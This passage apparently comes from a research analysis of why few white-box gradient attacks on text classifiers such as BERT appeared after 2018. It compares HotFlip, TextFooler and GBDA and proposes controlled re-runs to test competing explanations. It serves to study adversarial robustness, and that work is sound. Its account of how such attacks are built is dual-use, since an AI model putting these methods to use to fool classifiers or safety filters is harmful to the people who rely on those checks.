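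| No differentiable measure of change | difficulty stated, effect of timing inferred | late arrival of attacks like GBDA | the same |
| Query-based attacks worked | inferred from results | yes, from 2018 | less well, since BERT resisted them more |
| Attackers lack the weights | motive stated, effect on white-box work inferred | yes, including the decline | yes |
| BERT was new | gap stated in 2019, cause inferred | no | low total, but not the preference for queries |
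| Gradients went into training | inferred from dates | possible | possible |

The preference for attacks that assume realistic access to the model fits the timing best. Researchers began stating this preference in 2018, and the number of new white-box attacks fell afterwards. The success of query-based attacks probably reinforced it. The discreteness of text also made early gradient attacks awkward and often weak, which would have made query-based attacks more attractive. Even fewer attacks targeted transformers because BERT had only recently been released.

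This ranking is tentative. The fall from nine papers in three years to five in two is small, and a few missing papers could change it. Authors may also have chosen a method first and justified it afterward with the motives they state.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A fuller count would include both query-based and white-box attacks, and record each attack's year, victim model and required access. If the discreteness of text was the main cause, the white-box share should have been low from the start. If the preference for realism mattered more, the share should have fallen after 2018 for both LSTMs and transformers. If BERT's newness was the only cause, both kinds of attack on BERT should have been scarce, and the white-box share on older models should not have changed.

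The count should also record whether the authors trained the victim model themselves. If they did, the lack of access was a restriction they chose for the experiment. A large share of such papers would suggest that researchers' preferences mattered more than practical obstacles.

Re-running HotFlip, an older method, would test the technical explanations. Its results on BERT have conflicted under different rules, so a more tightly controlled comparison could give HotFlip and TextFooler the same synonym lists, sentence-similarity filter and BERT classifiers, using only tools available by the end of 2018. If HotFlip matched TextFooler, a competitive gradient-based attack was already possible when BERT appeared. If it did much worse, even when it recomputed gradients after every edit and checked the actual loss, that would strengthen the explanation that discrete text is hard to search.

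To test whether white-box attacks were few because measures of change were missing, researchers could replace GBDA's language model and BERTScore penalties with a penalty on changed positions and a filter on the finished texts. People would then label the successful examples without seeing the original label. If about as many examples kept their correct label as with the full attack, researchers could have built a similar attack before 2019.
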